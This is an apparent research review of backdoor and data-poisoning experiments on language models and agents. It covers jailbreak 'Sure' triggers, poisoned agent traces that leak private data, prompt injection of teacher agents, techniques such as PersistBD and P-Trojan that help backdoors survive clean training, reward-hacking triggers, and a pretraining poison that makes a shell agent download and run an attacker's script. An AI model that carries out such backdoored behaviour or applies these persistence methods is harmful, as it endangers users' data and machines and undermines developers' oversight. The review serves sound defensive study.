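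Tan and colleagues therefore left the harmful answers out. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request followed by a trigger word, and the whole answer was "Sure". The dataset also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and a larger amount of ordinary instruction data. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models began almost every answer to a request containing the trigger with "Sure". Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often continued with a harmful answer, although the training data contained none. The attack success rate rose to about 80%. The threshold was similar for small and large datasets, much as Souly and colleagues had found in their finetuning runs.

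The backdoor was less selective than these figures suggest. On average, the ASR was only about five times higher with the trigger than without it, so the finetuned models must still have answered a noticeable share of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The poisoned examples would pass a filter that checks only the answers, but a filter that also checks the requests would find harmful requests followed by agreement. These harmful requests may be essential to the attack, since Tan and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues achieved an ASR of only about 10% when they paired "Sure" with harmless questions.

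GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure", but unlike the Llama models, it usually stopped there. The poisoned examples taught all of these models to agree, and what they wrote next depended on their earlier training. The knowledge in the harmful answers must also have come from that training, since the poisoned examples contained none of it. The attack therefore unlocks an ability the starting model already has, and its success depends on the choice of starting model.

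### Poisoned agents

A backdoor in an agent can cause actions as well as text. Developers often train an agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned traces of an agent using software tools to serve a shop's customers and traces of an agent browsing websites. In most of their experiments, the backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker.

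The ASR rose abruptly as the number of poisoned samples increased. In a set of about 4,000 customer-service samples, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 produced an ASR of only 1%, but 100 produced an ASR of 97%. A researcher who had stopped at 80 might have concluded that the attack didn't work. In the web-browsing dataset of about 45,000 samples, 225 poisoned samples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 produced an ASR of 99%.

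The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so their performance did not reveal the backdoor. This partly depended on the target behaviour, because an agent can leak data and still finish its task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained an agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack success rate was 69% and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

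The choice of trigger also had a large effect on the attack's success. With 5% of the web-browsing data poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens that resembled ordinary accessibility text gave an ASR of 98%, while a random-looking string of the same length gave only 8%. Tan and colleagues found that any word worked as a trigger, but they tested only single words, which may be easier to learn than a long random string.

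Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not edit the dataset directly. Many developers collect traces by running a strong "teacher" agent on websites and tools, then finetune a smaller "student" on those traces. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in a tool's output. If the teacher follows them, the malicious action becomes part of a trace, and the student learns to imitate it. With 2.3% of the web samples poisoned, the student followed the same hidden instructions in 92% of tasks. With 5% of the customer-service samples poisoned, it did so in every task.

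Some of this success comes from prompt injection, a weakness that leads agents to sometimes obey instructions hidden in text, even without any poisoning. The hidden text in this attack is itself such an instruction. Without poisoning, Boisvert and colleagues found success rates of 41% on the web tasks and 17% on the customer-service tasks. Finetuning raised both rates substantially, but the high starting rate on the web tasks makes the 92% there weaker evidence of a backdoor. Even so, the attacker in this experiment needs no more access than someone who poisons pretraining data, since both only have to publish something and wait for it to enter the training set.

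### Survival through later training

Researchers also use finetuning to test whether later training removes a backdoor. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with safety training. One backdoor made the model write code with security flaws when the trigger was present. It stayed active through reinforcement learning in which a preference model rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this increase could be noise, or that the model had become better at writing code.

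*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how an outsider could have inserted one, because the researchers controlled the training themselves. Later persistence experiments have the same limitation, though they use more varied models and kinds of clean training.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a developer who downloads a coding model without knowing that it has a backdoor. They inserted the backdoor using 2,345 pairs of examples, in which one example contained the trigger and the malicious command and the other contained neither. They then trained the model for 3,000 steps of supervised finetuning on clean coding traces, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on real software problems.

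Supervised finetuning (SFT) removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three sizes of model. All the ordinary backdoors started with an ASR of 100%. The strengthened versions come from PersistBD, an attack that trains the backdoored model further before release to help the backdoor survive later training.

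| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after SFT | Ordinary backdoor after RL | Strengthened backdoor after SFT | Strengthened backdoor after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one or two prompts and are best read as no change. The survival rates also depend on the set-up. In a supplementary experiment, the data for inserting the backdoor, testing it and retraining the model partly overlapped. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model kept an ASR of 40% and the 3-billion-parameter model kept 49%. The largest model is also a doubtful example of a hidden backdoor, because a developer who ran a standard coding benchmark would have seen that something was wrong. The model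 solved 34% of the problems before the backdoor was inserted and only 7% afterwards.

Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of SFT by looking at a single training step. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the target behaviour in response to the trigger. Let *g* be the gradient of this loss, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise it fastest, and let *h* be the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean training step moves the weights a small distance *η* in the direction −*h*. The backdoor loss then changes by approximately

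−*η* (*g* · *h*)

If *g* and *h* point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and clean training lowers the backdoor loss, which reinforces the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product for the ordinary backdoor in all three models, which fits the large drop in ASR. For the strengthened backdoors, the product was slightly positive.

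The starting value of *L* also matters, because a strongly learned backdoor has to weaken more before it stops working. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with a similar gradient product, the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. However, the formula describes only one small step, and both gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict how much of the backdoor will remain after 3,000 steps.

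The choice of clean data also affects how much of the backdoor survives. Zhan and colleagues continued SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps with the same traces, and the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. When they then switched to traces that the model had never seen, the ASR dropped to 2%. However, the new traces recorded failed attempts at tasks rather than successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. The results still suggest that clean training should not be judged only by its length.

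Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors were far more persistent. They poisoned 50% of the customer-service data or 25% of the web-browsing data, then finetuned the resulting models on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for web browsing. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the malicious action at any point in a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues checked a single continuation of each prompt, which gives a backdoor fewer chances to appear. The two studies also used different tasks, triggers and clean data. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them accounts for the gap.

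A model may also go through several rounds of finetuning by different users. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) finetuned backdoored models first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted, then on tasks from other fields. Established attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. P-Trojan, an attack in which the attacker chooses the trigger so that the backdoor and clean gradients align, kept over 99%.

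A comparison on film reviews supports this explanation of persistence. Cui and colleagues measured how closely the gradients aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean finetuning. A P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. The method worked less well for coding agents. In their supplementary experiment, Zhan and colleagues adapted it and found an ASR of 52% after SFT, compared with 40% for the ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD.

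Reinforcement learning seems to do little to remove these backdoors because the reward doesn't penalize the malicious action. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7% and trained it for three rounds on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, and its ASR ended at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the agent never lost a reward for the malicious action. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then finished its task would have received the full reward.

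### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In the experiments above, clean data added after a backdoor has formed either weakens it or has no effect on it. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that do almost nothing by themselves but produce a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on an effect that researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog call subliminal learning. A "student" model can pick up a trait from text written by a "teacher" model even if the text seems unrelated to the trait, provided that both started as the same model. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words, for users with a particular first name. The name served as the trigger.

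A student finetuned on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German. The new student used German in 72% of its answers to questions that mentioned the trigger name, and in none of its answers to other questions. The longer training doesn't explain this, because a student trained for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still never used German. Even with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, the rate was at most 4%.

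The effect also appeared without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues finetuned models on 600 examples that paired the trigger name with bird names that went out of use long ago. These examples alone had little effect. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with other users' names and modern bird names, one model gave 19th-century-style answers to 72% of general questions that mentioned the trigger name.

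Clarke and colleagues also ran an experiment on reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored. The poisoned examples showed a model doing this on minor tasks, under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asked it only to pass the scoring. The clean examples showed ordinary answers under a normal system prompt. After finetuning, the researchers asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice. With 970 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the scoring prompt, up from 4.3% before finetuning. When only 20% of the 970 examples (about 194) were poisoned, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. Under the normal prompt the rate was 4.5%, so the scoring prompt was acting as a trigger.

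The rise from 7% to 16% is an average over three runs of one small model, and Clarke and colleagues used the point in each run where the rate was highest. It is therefore weaker evidence than the much larger effects in the German and bird-name experiments, though it is the result most relevant to safety.

Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as an explanation. The student sees a trait in the poisoned examples and can attribute it to two things, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) or the trigger. Let *θ* be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, *x* the part that the student attributes to the task, and *z* the part that it attributes to the trigger. With *n* poisoned examples and *m* clean ones, the student in effect chooses *x* and *z* to minimise

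*n*(*θ* − *x* − *z*)² + *q·m·x*² + *a·x*² + *c·z*²

- The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger.
- The second is the error on the clean examples. They contain the task but not the trait, so anything that the student attributes to the task is a mistake there. The number *q* runs from 0, if the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one, to 1, if it is the same.
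- The last two terms are penalties for moving away from the starting model. The task is a much more prominent part of the input than a single name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the model. This makes *a* much smaller than *c*.

At the minimum, small changes in *x* or *z* no longer reduce the total, which requires

*n*(*θ* − *x* − *z*) = (*a* + *q·m*)*x* = *c·z*

Solving for the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger gives

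*z*/*θ* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *q·m*))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the trigger's share is about 3% and the task's share is about 96%. Almost none of the trait then appears when an ordinary chat question contains the trigger name, because the question doesn't ask for a list of numbers. With 5,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1), the trigger's share rises to 63%, and with 100,000 it reaches 76%. The student learns from the clean lists that the task is not responsible for the trait, so it associates the trait with the trigger instead.

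The formula predicts that unrelated clean data won't help, since *q* = 0 removes *m* from the equation. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data did reduce the rate to zero. The formula also predicts a minimum amount of poison, because the trigger's share can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*), however much clean data there is. With 50 poisoned examples, this limit is about 3%. The student in the experiment needed about 500 poisoned examples.

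According to the formula, poisoned examples alone should never be enough, but one model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 of them with no clean data. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, although one of the two models Clarke and colleagues tested never learned the German backdoor with the simplest kind. In a test with risky financial advice, poisoned examples alone made the model misaligned, and they found no case where clean data was necessary.

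If the effect is common in practice, finetuning a model on a suspicious dataset alone could be a misleading test, because the dataset might look harmless and still create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with similar clean data. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether the effect also occurs in pretraining. A pretraining corpus contains billions of clean documents, but most of them may be too different from the poisoned ones to provide the necessary contrast. In the German experiment, more clean data also began to weaken the backdoor once the average batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update, contained less than one poisoned example. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would average far less than one per batch.

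### How the backdoor got there

Finetuning experiments are good evidence that a language model can contain a conditional rule that ordinary use doesn't reveal. They are also a practical way to find out which kinds of later training remove such a rule. It may not matter for either purpose that the researchers inserted the backdoor themselves, since neither requires knowing how a model would otherwise acquire one.

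The share of poisoned data matters much more if the question is whether text on the web could have created the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues put the trigger in half of the examples they used to insert their backdoor, and Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a quarter or a half of the data for the models that they later finetuned on clean examples. Nobody could supply close to that share of a pretraining corpus by posting web pages. Wan and colleagues used only 100 poisoned examples, but these were still about 2% of a dataset of 5,000.

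The poisoned examples in these experiments also show the model exactly what to do, in the format in which the trigger will later appear. A poisoned web page would reach the model before it had learned to act as an assistant. The model would have to learn the rule from scattered documents, keep it through the rest of pretraining, and apply it in conversations or tasks that look quite different from those documents. A finetuning experiment skips these steps, so a high ASR doesn't show how likely a model is to complete them.

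## Experiments that poison pretraining from scratch

A few research groups have tested directly whether a model can learn a backdoor from documents scattered through a huge corpus. They poison the corpus, train a model on it from random weights, and in most cases then turn it into an assistant or agent using clean data.

Poisoned documents make up a very small share of the training data in these experiments. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 100 billion tokens in batches of about 786,000 tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an average batch contained about four poisoned documents of roughly 200 tokens each. At 0.0005%, one of the lowest rates they tried, a poisoned document appeared about once every 49 batches.

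The poisoned documents also appear at random positions in the training data. The attacker has no influence over the post-training that follows and doesn't know the chat template used there, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins.

### Gibberish, leaked prompts, false beliefs and refusals

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2024. They used the code of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and used a separate set of models for each attack. They then applied SFT and DPO, using one public dataset of helpful conversations and another of safe answers to harmful requests.

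All the poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Zhang and colleagues wrote them in the chat templates of five existing models, then used a different template in post-training. A backdoor could work in the finished chatbot only if the model had generalized beyond the templates in the poisoned documents.

The gibberish attack was the most successful. In the poisoned documents, a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens in 100 billion, but not at 0.0001%. Gibberish is about the easiest target for an attack, since it takes no skill to produce and almost any random string counts as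 a success.

The prompt-leaking attack taught the model to repeat everything before the trigger. An attacker could use it to steal a company's private instructions to its chatbot. Clean models can also leak their prompts in response to a cleverly worded request, so Zhang and colleagues compared the backdoor with a handwritten one. They measured how much of the prompt was extracted in the best of ten attempts. The backdoor extracted more than the handwritten request from the larger models, but less from the 604-million-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

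The false-belief attack, which had no trigger, covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. Zhang and colleagues asked new questions about the same pairs and checked to which of two opposite answers the model assigned a higher probability. After post-training, the poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's answers more than the clean models did. This test is sensitive, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would give the attacker's answer when writing freely.

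Only the backdoor against refusals failed. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had removed it. They withdrew this explanation in the 2025 conference version, where they write that the models could not reliably produce the target behaviour even before safety training. The behaviour requires coherent answers to harmful requests, and the models had been trained on too little data to converse well.

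If the later account is right, there was hardly any backdoor to remove, and the experiment doesn't show whether a well-learned one would survive safety training. That account seems more plausible, although it is based on sample outputs from the base models rather than a measured success rate.

The models also performed poorly for their size, because Zhang and colleagues trained them so briefly. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. A more capable model might learn the refusal backdoor from the same documents.

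Short training doesn't seem to explain why some attacks worked. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The model learned both backdoors, and a poisoning rate of 0.01% was enough for the gibberish one. But they tested the model before any post-training, so their result confirms that pretraining can create these backdoors, not that they survive post-training.

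### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent do something harmful, which is more serious than making a chatbot produce gibberish. Their agent turns a user's request into a shell command, a typed instruction that the computer carries out. They tried to make it produce a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time and so do almost anything on the victim's machine.

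Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family. Pretraining used 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Clean post-training followed in three stages: supervised finetuning on about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them shell tasks; direct preference optimization on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety; and reinforcement learning on 200 automatically scored shell tasks. Each poisoned model was trained three times with different random seeds.

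One of the two triggers was the rare string that Zhang and colleagues had used, placed in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log file. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some, like those in the earlier study, contained a conversation in which the user's message includes the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated the rule linking the trigger to the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer. A language model wrote both kinds, on thousands of topics and in many styles.

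The table shows the results after all three stages of post-training. The first figure in each cell is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 samples contained the command. The figure in brackets is the share of individual samples that contained it.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | State the rule | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
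| Rare string | State the rule | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Ordinary file path | Demonstrate the behaviour | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Rare string | Demonstrate the behaviour | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The study's headline result, 92.7%, is only one cell of this table. Hu and colleagues gave the largest agent 995 requests containing file paths that appeared nowhere in the poison, and for 92.7% of them at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command. A single answer contained it about half the time. Across the three seeds, the first rate ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% and the second from 37.2% to 61.8%. Nearly all of these commands would have worked if pasted into a shell, according to a language model that judged a sample of them.

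The rare string was far weaker, and its successes were concentrated on a small share of prompts. If every sample had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Roughly one in six samples from those prompts contained the command, and none of the samples from the other prompts did. An attacker therefore gains less from repeated attempts than the "any of 32" measure suggests, unless the attempts use different prompts.

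Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks, which differed between the two tests, although Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary triggers are inherently stronger than rare ones. The requests with file paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. For the rare string, the researchers used tasks such as searching files or checking disks, and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything, so the attacker's command was a bizarre response to the request.

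The most important control was one unpoisoned model of each size, which Hu and colleagues put through the same training. None of these models ever produced the command, with or without a trigger, so the poison clearly caused the behaviour. It is less certain that the file path alone activates it. The tests without a trigger used general shell tasks and the rare-string prompts with the string removed, and the paper reports no test of the same set-up requests with another company's path. A poisoned agent might run the command for some of those requests too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

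Ordinary performance did not reveal the poison after either pretraining or post-training. On a standard test of shell tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

Clean SFT made this backdoor stronger. Averaged over the three seeds, the attack success rate for file paths in the 4-billion-parameter model was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test can't reveal what else it has learned. One of the three base models scored just 1.3%, which would have misled a developer testing it for the backdoor.

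Hu and colleagues could afford only one run for each lower poisoning rate. The results, all for the largest model, the rare string and documents that state the rule, are hard to interpret:

- At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the command appeared for 20.0% of prompts. This was the strongest of the three seeds.
- At 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, it appeared for 0.8%.
- At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it appeared for 1.4%.

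The last figure means that the model produced the command at least once on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, in about 22 of 32,000 samples. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, though tiny. Twenty times as many documents produced a slightly smaller effect, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The noise must be considerable, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents. In five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the finished agents never produced the command, though Souly and colleagues found 250 documents enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish.

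### Stated rules and demonstrated responses

Documents that stated the rule were more effective than documents that demonstrated it, even though demonstrations look much more like the conversations in which the backdoor has to work. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the agent to reply with the command when a message contains the trigger, and that clean post-training overwrites this response with tens of thousands of better replies to similar messages. In their account, a statement teaches what looks like a fact about the world, such as that a certain path calls for a certain set-up step. Clean examples show the agent how to answer requests but never contradict the supposed fact, so the agent can still rely on it when choosing a command.

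This has a precedent in finetuning. As Hu and colleagues note, Rowan Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on synthetic documents that assert something false can give it a belief that it later acts on.

The explanation is reasonable but untested. Post-training can overwrite a demonstrated response only if the base model had already learned it. The base models trained on demonstrations produced the command for at most 0.3% of prompts on average, but the rate may have been this low because the test's format differed from the poison's. Checking this would require prompting a base model in one of the templates used in the poison and comparing the result with its behaviour after SFT. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the demonstrations never taught a response that carried over to another format.

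Demonstrations don't always fail. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations throughout, with the same rare string and the same poisoning rate, and their gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost intact. Perhaps this was because their clean data contained nothing that competed with it directly, whereas the SFT data for the shell agent was full of correct commands. Hu and colleagues also wrote the statements in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and a model may more easily apply a rule in a new context if it was trained on that rule in more contexts.

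### A response that never appears in the corpus

In all these attacks, the poisoned text contains or describes the target behaviour, so a developer who knew what to look for could search the corpus for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a search can fail, because models can learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the training data.

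The poisoning was meant to protect datasets. A publisher could add a few strange texts to a dataset, then test whether someone else's model gives a secret response to a secret prompt, which would show that the model had trained on the dataset. The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten tokens.

The method relies on gradient alignment, which also explains why some finetuned backdoors survive clean training. Bouaziz and colleagues used an already trained model to search for texts whose combined gradient points in a similar direction to that of the secret prompt and response. Training a model on these texts therefore also teaches it the secret prompt and response, even though the texts share no sequence of words with them.

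They scattered the texts through the training corpora of new models, at 0.003% of tokens, and trained the models from different starting weights. Each model's score was the share of tokens in the secret response that ranked among its 20 most likely predictions for that position. For five-token responses, the score was 20% in a model with 135 million parameters, 80% with 360 million and 100% with 1.4 billion. The largest model also trained on twice as many tokens as the other two, and therefore on twice as many poisoned tokens, which may account for part of the increase.

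These scores aren't comparable with an attack success rate, because a token in the top 20 may not be the one the model outputs. But they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model not trained on the poison would have about a 0.04% chance of including a given secret token in its top 20. For the largest model, Bouaziz and colleagues put the probability of a chance result below 1 in 10⁵⁴. That probability is strong evidence that the model trained on the poison, but it doesn't measure how reliably the backdoor works.

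The secret survived a further billion tokens of clean text without any loss. However, that text came from the same sources as the pretraining corpus, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test SFT, DPO or RL. An attacker using their method also has to do more than post documents. The attacker needs a similar model to work from, and the method works best when the attacker knows how the target model divides text into tokens. With a different tokeniser, the average score for the 360-million-parameter model was 59%. The resulting texts are incoherent, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

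### A preference that fades after finetuning

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, obtained the least worrying result for finished assistants. They mainly studied whether comments on public web pages can reach a training corpus, but they also trained models to see what such comments would do. The poison favoured one brand over another, for three pairs of brands. Because it had no trigger, it planted a belief rather than a backdoor, but the belief had to survive the same stages of training as a backdoor would.

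They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 40 tokens per parameter, then applied SFT with clean chat and safety data. As in the earlier false-belief experiments, they checked which brand's answer the model assigned a higher probability. The table shows how much more often models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% favored the attacker's brand than clean models of the same size did.

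| Model size | Rise in the base model | Rise after SFT | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The base models all learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during SFT. The scores come from 20 held-out questions for each pair of brands, so the small difference between the two largest models is probably noise. The overall decline is too large to dismiss that way. The corpus grew with the model, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet it kept less of the preference.

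Lowering the poisoning rate weakened the effect less in larger base models. At 0.001%, the preference rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. After SFT, the increases were 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively.

Graf and colleagues also tested three formats for the poison: transcripts between a user and an assistant, text with plain question-and-answer labels, and text with no labels. All three worked in the base models. After SFT, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 points of the effect from the transcripts and 2.2 points from the labelled questions, but nothing from the unlabelled text.

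This result fits poorly with the idea that stated beliefs survive SFT and imitated responses don't. The unlabelled texts were questions followed by assertions that one brand is better, which is close to stating a belief in ordinary prose, yet SFT erased their effect most thoroughly in the largest model. The variety of the documents may explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of brands, so at the highest rate the largest model must have seen each one many thousands of times. The half a million documents behind the shell-command backdoor covered 10,000 topics. A model can memorise 40 texts without forming a general belief, and SFT might easily disturb that memory. Nobody has tested this by changing only the variety of the documents.

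### Small models, short training and fixed behaviours

The largest model in any of these studies has 7 billion parameters, and their results conflict on the effect of model size. The command backdoor became much stronger in larger models, but results varied so widely between seeds that the strongest backdoor at 0.6 billion parameters outperformed the weakest at 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only for prompt leaking, and Graf and colleagues found that backdoors persisted less in larger models. The studies differ in target behaviour, post-training data and amount of poison, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Extending one of these trends to a commercial model perhaps a hundred times larger would be rash.

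Training was also short. The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, and the 4-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues on 25. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 800. At a fixed poisoning rate, longer training adds both poisoned and clean documents, so it is hard to predict which way the result would move. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to expect a change, because it found that the sensitivity of OLMo-style models to poison depended on how far training had progressed, as well as on model size. However, its experiments measured how much the poison damaged predictions of clean text and did not test a backdoor.

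After pretraining, the poisoned models received less training than commercial models do. None went through a separate midtraining phase, and Hu and colleagues list the effect of midtraining on poison as unknown. Only Hu and colleagues' models received any RL, on 200 tasks, compared with about 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3. The researchers placed the poisoned documents directly in the corpus, so the success rates apply only to poison that has already got past crawlers and filters.

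The target behaviours that worked were all simple and fixed: random characters, a copy of the prompt, one unchanging command, a short secret, or a preference between two names. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown whether pretraining poison could plant behaviour that adapts, such as a coding agent that writes a different subtle flaw into each program. The refusal backdoor was the only one that required a model to compose a new, coherent answer to every request, and it failed. Tan and colleagues created that kind of backdoor by finetuning with only about 50 poisoned examples, but their models could already hold a conversation.

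## Experiments that count the poisoned examples needed at each stage

In most experiments on poisoning pretraining data, researchers set the amount of poison as a share of the data, usually 0.1%. Measured that way, attacks on large models look impractical because they require so many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. For Olmo 3, it would be about 3.5 million. Souly and colleagues suspected that the share was the wrong measure, so they held the number of poisoned documents fixed while they increased the clean data, first in pretraining and then in finetuning.

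### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

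The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and checked whether the trigger raised the perplexity of what it wrote by more than 50.

The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares work out as follows:

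- poison: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- share of the 600-million-parameter model's data: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents to match the smallest one. It would have needed about 5,400 if success depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned.

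250 is the smaller of the two counts that worked, and the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. In the training curves that Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have fallen just short of the threshold. The 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250. With 250 documents, it ended with a weaker effect than the others, a rise of about 240 compared with 400 or more. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

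In the main comparison, larger models also had more data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden an effect of dilution. The extra runs on half and double the data provide direct evidence against such an effect, though only over a fourfold range. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish at about the same poison count whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

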